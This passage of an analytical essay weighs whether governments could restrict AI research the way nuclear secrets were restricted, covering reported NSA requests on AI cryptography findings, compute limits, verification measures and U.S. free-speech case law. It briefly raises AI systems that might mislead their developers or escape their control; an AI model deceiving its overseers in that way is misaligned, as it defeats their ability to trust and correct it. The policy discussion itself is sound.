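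The restraint on cryptography may not have been entirely voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research some weeks earlier. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The Turkish newspaper *Sabah* gives a similar account in *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) and notes that there was no official confirmation.

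*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken modern encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused, and no report shows whether Chen's instruction was a response to the NSA.

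On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the warning followed private disclosures from AI companies. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other government offices said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

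If the reports are accurate, the NSA's 2026 request went further than its manuscript reviews of the 1980s, because it asked companies to stop the work itself rather than to show the agency papers afterward. Both cases involved private researchers doing general research in mathematics. But the reports mention no penalty for refusing, and the request concerned what AI systems might discover about codes, not how developers train them. OpenAI and Anthropic defended continued testing in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

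Other American measures apply to AI models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's unpublished framework for AI as a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30.

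The administration has also restricted publication by one of its own research bodies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests models before release and used to publish its assessments. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told it in June to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order. It continued testing in private. This is ordinary control of the government's own work, but it leaves outside researchers with less information about what the models can do.

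As far as the public record shows, none of these measures would require the university researcher to submit her optimizer paper to anyone. They also don't stop a company from designing a more efficient AI chip.

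## Would review of algorithms and chips work, and what would it cost?

Nuclear secrecy benefited from several conditions that AI secrecy may lack. In the 1940s officials could usually recognize a dangerous result, and most countries would have needed years to reach it on their own. A bomb also required scarce material, and nearly all of the few people who knew how to build one worked for a government. Research on AI chips meets more of these conditions than research on AI algorithms does.

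### How algorithms and chips compare with nuclear weapons

| Condition | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | AI algorithms | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can recognize a dangerous result | Usually, from its subject | Often not until someone tests it at scale | Easier for a finished design than for early research |
| Outsiders would need a long time to find it | Years | Perhaps months | Probably years, for manufacturing methods |
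| Using it takes something scarce | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large groups of chips, though discovery may take few | A handful of factories |
| Few people have the knowledge | Yes, mostly inside secret programmes | Probably tens of thousands | Part of a wider group of about 100,000 |
| Those people work for the government | Nearly all | Few | Few |

An important algorithm is hard to recognize because it can look minor in a small test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, by training small models of both. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The paper's extrapolation of this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the training scale common in 2017 and about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. A reviewer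 who saw only the smallest tests would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones.

Chips are easier to judge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) notes that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do, but that inspectors could work out its performance from its design files or by taking a finished chip apart. Early research on materials or manufacturing would be harder to assess, since nobody may know yet which chips it will lead to.

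Outsiders can also catch up faster in algorithms. Secrecy about centrifuges may have delayed some countries by ten or twenty years, but AI secrets seem to last for months. Scher expects that a group cut off from the leading companies' unpublished methods could still learn what the open-source community knows, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. These guesses are rough but plausible, because a method is often a small piece of knowledge that an employee can remember and take to another company.

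Companies may lengthen the delay by keeping their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the largest, notes that this could slow the smaller ones substantially. In its model, they still catch up in the long run as long as the methods everyone shares keep improving, however slowly.

Estimates of how many people an AI review regime would have to watch vary widely. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 to 2,000, and the total including hardware companies and others at around 100,000. His 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate. Most of these people work in the private sector, so a government can't direct them as it directed the staff of Los Alamos.

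Chip research is easier to control mainly because its results have to pass through a few companies. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, supply the main software for designing chips, and a designer also needs a kit of technical data specific to the factory that will make the chip. Scher suggests that these suppliers could help inspectors confine the tools to permitted projects. If a forbidden design got past that check, inspectors could still catch it at the factory. Scher speculated in his talk that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

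But this bottleneck also weakens the case for reviewing papers on chip design. If inspectors control the factories, they can stop anyone from manufacturing a forbidden design, even a widely published one. Research that makes chips easier to manufacture could help people get around the bottleneck, so the case for reviewing it is the strongest of any AI-related research.

### How much computing power does a discovery take?

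If developing a new algorithm took a large data centre, governments could control algorithmic research by controlling chips and would have little need to review papers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests whether new algorithms require that much compute. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft agreement.

He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the training runs the paper reported, and noted the hardware's capacity in operations per second. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained all their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

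Barnett then checked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under various limits. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of about 10<sup>21</sup> total operations, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and researchers could test them without training a whole model. A few of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to develop.

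Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft would leave groups of 16 H100 chips unmonitored, twice Barnett's eight. At the speed its drafters assume, 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations in under 18 hours. The version Scher described in August 2025 set the limit at eight, and Scher and colleagues write that governments might have to return to that number. They chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips and partly because small groups are hard to find. By their estimate, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle below 100. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every group of eight. With either limit, governments would therefore have to stop many discoveries by influencing researchers rather than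 by finding the hardware.

Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They cover only pretraining, and they leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that an idea holds up at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. But researchers with few chips would probably have run experiments that used less computing than the ones he counted. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's cap on a single training run. Limits on computing would then matter much more. But the trend comes from years when companies kept buying more chips, so the innovations may not have needed that much computing.

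Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data produced most of the gains up to 2023. Because both changes brought larger benefits in larger training runs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress. With less computing, researchers would find it harder to discover such methods and to benefit from them.

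The transformer, however, took little computing to discover, even though most of its value appeared later, at larger scale. The better balance corrected earlier advice that was wrong partly because it was based on experiments that were too small. A strict limit on computing might therefore have prevented that correction but not the discovery of the transformer, which was worth far more.

The draft's cap is also too high to remove most of the benefit of scale. The transformer's estimated 350-fold advantage is for training runs of about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the cap would allow runs more than 70 times larger. The estimate is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading system. The study also leaves out recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at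 a task.

A cap might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to them because they expected computing power to grow. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work well on little hardware, as Barnett also expects. Those discoveries would threaten the agreement most, because people could use them outside monitored data centres. A cap would therefore probably slow progress somewhat, but also push it towards methods that are harder to police.

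### How could inspectors check?

Scher catalogues 28 measures that governments could use to check whether others were obeying a ban on AI research, in four groups.

| Purpose | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitor known organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, preregistration, prepublication review |
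| Check what known chips are doing | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, screening of what people ask AI systems to do |
| Stop dangerous knowledge and systems from spreading | 3 | Better security for unpublished algorithms, limits on AI systems that can do AI research |

He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other precedents are weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

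Preregistration and prepublication review come closest to a review regime in the ordinary sense. They would apply to researchers doing controlled work, which is legal but close to what the agreement bans. Under the draft, the university researcher with an idea for a more efficient optimizer could apparently post her results before anyone had reviewed them.

With preregistration, she would send her research plan to the authority before starting. Software could screen most plans, so she might get an answer much faster than a doctor gets approval for a clinical trial. Preregistration would mainly make honest researchers less likely to do banned work by accident. It would also leave dishonest ones with fewer excuses. If a banned project came to light, either the authority had wrongly cleared it or somebody had evaded registration, which would be a clear violation. The weakness, as Scher acknowledges,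 is that nobody can predict well what research will lead to. She might honestly plan a minor improvement and end up halving the cost of training.

Prepublication review would catch that result if the reviewers understood its importance. She would submit her findings, and the authority would check whether they amounted to banned research, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers. She would also have to stop developing her code in a public repository, a common practice among computer scientists, because the method could otherwise spread before she had written a paper.

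Neither procedure would affect someone who ignored it. But as Scher points out, the draft's inspections of training code would limit what that person could do with a discovery. A group with a small secret laboratory could find a better algorithm but couldn't use it on the large clusters that inspectors knew about. These inspections are probably the most useful measure in the catalogue, because they don't require anyone to catch the researchers. They would fail if the group had a large data centre that inspectors hadn't found.

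Much of the effect would come from people who obeyed the law. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, as investors withdrew and researchers found other jobs. He calls the figure speculative and notes that it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

If the guess is right, the arithmetic supports the drafters' case. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a twenty-year ban that cut effort to 10 percent of normal would allow two years' normal progress, a ninefold gain at the draft's assumed rate of threefold a year. At 1 percent effort, the gain over twenty years would be only about 25 percent. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers today often duplicate each other's work, and a tenth of them could make much more than a tenth of the progress.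 Those who carried on illegally might also be unusually determined, but they would have few chips and few colleagues they could talk to.

Automated research could undo this advantage. Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A ban on human research works partly because experts are rare and risk prison, but anyone with the hardware can copy an AI system, and it has no career to protect. Once such systems could do the work without experts, a secret project would need only computing power. Inspectors would have to find out what every capable AI system was being asked to do, including systems running on small groups of chips. Scher thinks close monitoring of AI systems would at least raise fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people, though. He would also try to stop developers from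 building systems that can do AI research, but nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a system can do.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Even if officials could keep an AI method secret, doing so might cause harm by denying the method to people who would use it for protection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to weigh this harm against the benefit of keeping the method from people who would misuse it. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, when several researchers had argued that publishing such models made everyone safer.

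In the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It most helps those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a solution exists, and how easily it would spread.

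Publishing a software flaw is usually worthwhile because the company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. The case for publication is weaker still in nuclear engineering. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but it wouldn't have helped anyone protect them.

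Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognize each other by voice, and no software patch can change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it. They conclude tentatively that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

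Shevlane and Dafoe stress that their framework leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of publication, so it can't settle the policy question alone. It also concerns deliberate misuse, whereas the MIRI draft is mainly about a system that its own developers can't control. They suggest extending the framework to such accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. On that view, publishing a more efficient optimizer would help careless developers as much as careful ones and would do nothing to make their systems safer. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would be much more useful to careful developers. The argument therefore supports review of some AI research but counts against a rule that treats every advance in methods alike.

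Publishing the details of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 would at first help attackers more than defenders, because operators need years to replace encryption across the internet. Publication would carry little risk once most operators had upgraded. Automated research may shorten the period in which secrecy is useful, because it could give attackers the expertise to rediscover such findings.

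### What would the restrictions cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI systems, giving up the American lead in AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Scher's talk compared the stakes with those of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for the main chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets sales against share values, but AI is clearly the much larger business.

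They reply that the draft's exemptions would preserve many of the benefits, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Their reply depends mainly on the second point, which rests on an estimate that experts dispute. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpassed people at every task, so most put the chance lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably reject a ban that lasts for decades.

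A ban might also slow the safety research that is supposed to make it possible to lift the ban. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and they increasingly use AI systems as assistants. If governments froze capabilities, researchers would have more time but weaker tools and less realistic models to test. One alternative is to keep developing somewhat more powerful systems under tight control and use them for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

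Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be able to solve the hard parts of alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be dangerous to build. Developers would also need to know that the systems were not misleading them. These are good reasons not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but less persuasive reasons to restrict the methods that human safety researchers can use. How much the restrictions hindered safety research would depend heavily on how generously officials granted the draft's exemptions for safety testing. A method that makes a model easier to understand or steer may also make it more capable, and reviewers would have to decide which effect mattered more.

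The authority that made those decisions would have great power, which its members could abuse. The draft's supporters argue that without such an authority, a private company could build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a serious possibility, but it requires somebody to solve alignment, and the main argument for the draft is that nobody is on track to do so. The comparison also does not make the new authority safer. Scher and colleagues suggest giving it narrow powers, putting it under the control of several countries and being open about how officials use those powers. Openness may be hard to sustain, because a detailed public list of forbidden methods would show evaders where to look. The Department of Energy restricts access to its classification guides for a similar reason.

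Some of the measures in Scher's catalogue would be highly intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where nobody may bring a phone. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He proposes automated checks that would pass a case to a human inspector only when they found something suspicious, which would reduce the intrusion for researchers. One measure would reach far more people, including anyone who used a chatbot. To detect automated research, governments would have software examine everything that users ask of AI systems on monitored chips. Companies already screen requests for other forbidden uses, but under the agreement they would also have to prove to outside inspectors that their screening was complete.

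Reviewers also tend to restrict too much, because an official may be blamed for a disaster after clearing a dangerous paper, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless one is blocked. The 2025 suspension of biological research halted tuberculosis projects that posed little risk of a pandemic, and nuclear officials have kept information about decades-old storage sites secret. Supporters of AI restrictions reply that they want the rules to be as narrow as possible. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, though they allow that the rules may need to be "somewhat broad within AI". The NSA's record with cryptography papers is mildly encouraging, but the agency had a reason to be moderate because authors could ignore it. A body that could ban research would lack that restraint unless researchers had a real right of appeal.

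The last major drawback is the disadvantage to countries that obeyed while others did not. Scher and colleagues estimate that even an agreement between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because companies in other countries would catch up. To prevent this, they propose denying chips to countries outside the agreement, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects. Scher also argued in the talk that a country would gain less by cheating than in a nuclear arms race, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builders too. That argument would restrain only governments that believed it. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

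Members could also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for about two decades. In his talk, Scher said that verifying a research ban was one of the plan's weak points, and he worried that the American and Chinese governments might each divert some chips and a few top scientists to a secret project. Such a project could hide its researchers and a small cluster fairly easily, but it would need many thousands of chips to train a system larger than today's best, and intelligence agencies have a much better chance of finding those.

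## Could the United States lawfully impose such a review?

If the United States joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, American researchers could still challenge the research ban in U.S. courts. A treaty can't authorize what the Constitution forbids, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans imposed on speech before it takes place.

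### The rule against prior restraint

In the 1920s a Minnesota law let judges shut down newspapers they found "malicious, scandalous and defamatory". Officials used it against Jay Near, whose Minneapolis paper accused them of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. The state could punish Near for libel after he published, but it couldn't stop him from publishing. The majority allowed a few exceptions, such as in wartime, when a government might stop someone from revealing when troopships would sail.

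In 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Classification did not by itself stop the newspapers, so the government asked the courts to block publication. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such a ban, and all nine justices wrote separately. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

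Mark and Scher treat Stewart's words as the test for any ban on publishing AI research and cite the Court's unsigned opinion as the source. Those words come from a separate opinion that only two justices signed. Justice Brennan proposed a stricter test, which would require the government to prove that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. A future court could choose either test or write another for scientific research, but it would probably still demand strong evidence.

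### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent for censoring technical information is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, planned to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

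On February 27, 1979, the magazine's managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. The department's classification director and a senior colleague concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data. Officials called the editors on March 1 and met them the next day. The officials warned that publication would break the Atomic Energy Act and help other countries, and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The editors replied that they would publish the article unless a court stopped them.

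Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court reaches a final decision, so Warren relied on sworn statements rather than a full trial. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Hans Bethe supported the government, even though censors had cut several sentences from his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Warren concluded that the magazine's article contained ideas he couldn't find in open literature, and he found no correct public description of the design used in American weapons.

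He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might speed up a medium-sized country's work by helping it avoid "blind alleys". To show how much a simple idea can matter, he described a mistake French physicists made in the late 1930s. Their equations for a chain reaction did not fully account for neutrons causing further fissions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

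Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct him. Wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren said the Pentagon Papers were different because they dealt with events at least three years old and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He also noted that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data, but said he would have granted the injunction even without it.

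Advocates of AI restrictions could borrow Warren's comparison of mistakes, because they too want to prevent an irreversible catastrophe. But that reasoning alone would justify censoring almost anything if the feared harm were terrible enough. Warren had stronger grounds, since hydrogen bombs existed and nobody doubted what they could do. His finding that the damage would be "immediate" is weaker, because he based it on the article's power to speed up other countries' programmes, which might still have taken years.

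The Federation of American Scientists told the court that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren followed its suggestion and offered to appoint five mediators, but the two sides did not agree to this. The injunction took effect that day.

The government dropped the case because another Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, had published a letter with similar information. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of a single word, "DISMISSED", dated October 1. By then, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

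The magazine printed the article in November. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classified information. As a federal trial court opinion, it can persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, even in the same district. No appeals court has ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

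Another test may not come soon, because private parties usually comply with official requests and prosecutors avoid trials that might expose more secrets. Mark and Scher cite the 2008 case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was accused of giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some containing nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act.

### What *Bernstein* and *Junger* settled

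Unlike Morland's article, which could only inform people, computer code can also make a machine do something. This makes it harder to decide how far the First Amendment protects code.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he sent its source code and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992. The department told him he needed a licence to export them. Bernstein sued, arguing that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The trial judge agreed, as did two of the three appeal judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999).

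The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. It found the rules unconstitutional because they combined three things: they required cryptographers to get permission before publishing source code, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and offered no adequate review by a court. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the version a computer runs.

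The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion less than five months later, on September 30, 1999, when it voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never decided the case. The panel's opinion therefore binds nobody. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, but the appeals court itself withdrew the opinion. They also read the panel as denying that object code is speech, but the panel left that question undecided.

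*Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the case of Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence, but not an electronic copy. The trial judge ruled against him.

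In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the licensing rules were constitutional. The government had changed them after oral argument, so the court sent the case back to the trial court.

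*Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, but not how strongly. Courts elsewhere have often allowed restrictions on working code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for instance, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. These cases offer little support for restricting an ordinary scientific paper, because someone who reads about a new optimizer must still write a program and find the chips to run it.

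### Algorithms, weights and licences

Mark and Scher apply these cases to the parts of an AI system. They think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code, discuss them and study similar techniques in graduate courses. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, since people don't use them to express ideas to each other. They see weights as instructions to a machine, much like object code.

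They are probably right about algorithms, though they note that courts may protect a company's code less than an academic's. Their argument about weights is weaker because it relies on the supposed ruling about object code. Their conclusion about weights may still be right for the reason given in *Corley*. Publishing weights gives everyone a working system, and a government can often regulate what a system does. A researcher might reply that she shares weights so that colleagues can study them, which is also scientific communication.

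Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research more harshly than a licensing scheme for AI models. They call the ban a classic prior restraint and the licensing scheme an administrative one. Courts accept a licensing scheme for speech if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify refusals. A scheme that is neutral about the content of speech may not need all these safeguards.

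Whether a licensing rule is lawful depends more on what the government licenses than on the rule's form. A rule requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing a paper would be administrative in form, but it would closely resemble the scheme the *Bernstein* panel rejected. Licensing an AI model is easier to defend because a model can carry out tasks as well as convey information.

The MIRI draft would have trouble meeting even the licensing standard, because it leaves its "dramatic" threshold undefined and provides no formal appeal. Congress could add a definition and an appeal when it put the agreement into American law. But if an American judge then allowed research that the international body had banned, the United States could be in breach of the agreement.

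Prior restraint law also fits badly with the reasons for restricting AI methods. A court considers whether a particular publication would cause grave harm, whereas Scher and colleagues worry mainly about the combined effect of many papers. Consider the university researcher whose optimizer halves the cost of training. To stop her from publishing, the government would have to show that:

- a system nobody has yet built would be catastrophic
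- her method would help someone build it
- other researchers would not soon have found something equally useful

Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI had caused no such destruction when they wrote in 2025. The government could much more easily justify an order against a paper explaining how to break widely used encryption, like the findings that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in 2026. Attackers might use it within days, and the harm would not depend on any future AI system.

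In another respect, Mark and Scher may overstate the obstacle. They treat classification of research as a classic prior restraint, but a definition they cite from *Alexander v. United States* (1993) covers orders that forbid communication in advance. An official who ordered a researcher not to publish a particular paper would be imposing a prior restraint. A law that made disclosure a crime would instead punish people afterwards. The government would have to show that such a law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is hard but easier than meeting Stewart's test. Justice White voted for the newspapers in 1971 but warned that the government might still prosecute them. Prosecution can't undo the publication of an algorithm, but the threat of it would deter many people from publishing.

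Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that courts will accept restrictions based on future harm. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching designated terrorist organizations about law and peaceful conflict resolution, although nobody had proved that an attack was imminent. But the case concerned help given directly to those organizations, and the Court said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional. Publishing a paper or a model for everyone is independent speech, so *Holder* is a weak precedent for restricting it.

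Mark and Scher analyse the release of models and the publication of research, but the MIRI draft would also forbid the research itself. Experiments are conduct, and federal law already requires advance approval for some private experiments with dangerous pathogens. A limit on large training runs could probably be defended in the same way. It may therefore be easier to forbid an experiment than a paper reporting it.

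That advantage shrinks when research needs little equipment, as with the innovations on Barnett's list that took almost no computing. Banning people from working out a better optimizer with pen and paper would come close to banning them from thinking about it. The draft's ban on teaching forbidden methods would restrict speech directly.

### Would Congress have to act, and could officials act fast enough?

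Even if such a review were constitutional, the agency imposing it would need legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher argue that regulating AI is plainly such a question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

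They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government give priority to defence orders, prevent hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it for part of its 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that use before the order was revoked. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, which is very different from blocking the release of a model or a paper.

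They are right that Congress would have to authorize a general review of AI research, but they go too far in writing that existing powers could not support classifying any AI research. Officials can already classify research the government pays for, and they could add unpublished algorithms to the export control list. Neither power would let them stop a privately funded researcher from posting a paper.

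Mark and Scher also fear that an agency with the right powers would write its rules too slowly. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, or 360 if a complex rule needs a 180-day comment period. Drafting the rule and answering comments take extra time.

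An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but their total omits the budget office's 60-day review, and the steps they list add up to 268 days. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, they would become about 2.2 times as efficient in 268 days. A threshold based on computing power could therefore be badly out of date before an agency had collected the information it needed.

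These delays are less of an obstacle than they seem from the day counts. Agencies can seek comments on a rule and its paperwork requirements at the same time. They can skip public comment for rules involving military or foreign affairs functions, or when they have good cause. Mark and Scher themselves cite an audit finding that agencies issued about a third of rules without advance notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control rules from the usual comment requirements.

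A classification office also doesn't need a new public rule for every scientific finding. The Department of Energy makes most of its daily classification decisions from internal guides, so slow rulemaking is mainly a problem for published licensing standards. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt both AI licensing and research classification from public comment and White House review. Without an explicit exemption, a court could strike down a rule issued without public comment. In 2022, a judge struck down the federal mask requirement for travellers partly because health officials had skipped public comment without good cause.

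A licensing agency would also normally have to give licence holders notice and a hearing before taking away their licences, though it could act first in an emergency, as officials do when they seize diseased food. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless the agency renews them, so that a company never acquires a permanent right. They leave open whether a company barred from releasing an expensive model could demand compensation.

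### Does the Atomic Energy Act already reach AI systems?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue on the CITP Blog that the Atomic Energy Act may apply when an AI system explains how to build a nuclear weapon. Restricted Data is secret whoever creates it, even if a model works out the design independently. They compare this with John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. They say the government classified his work.

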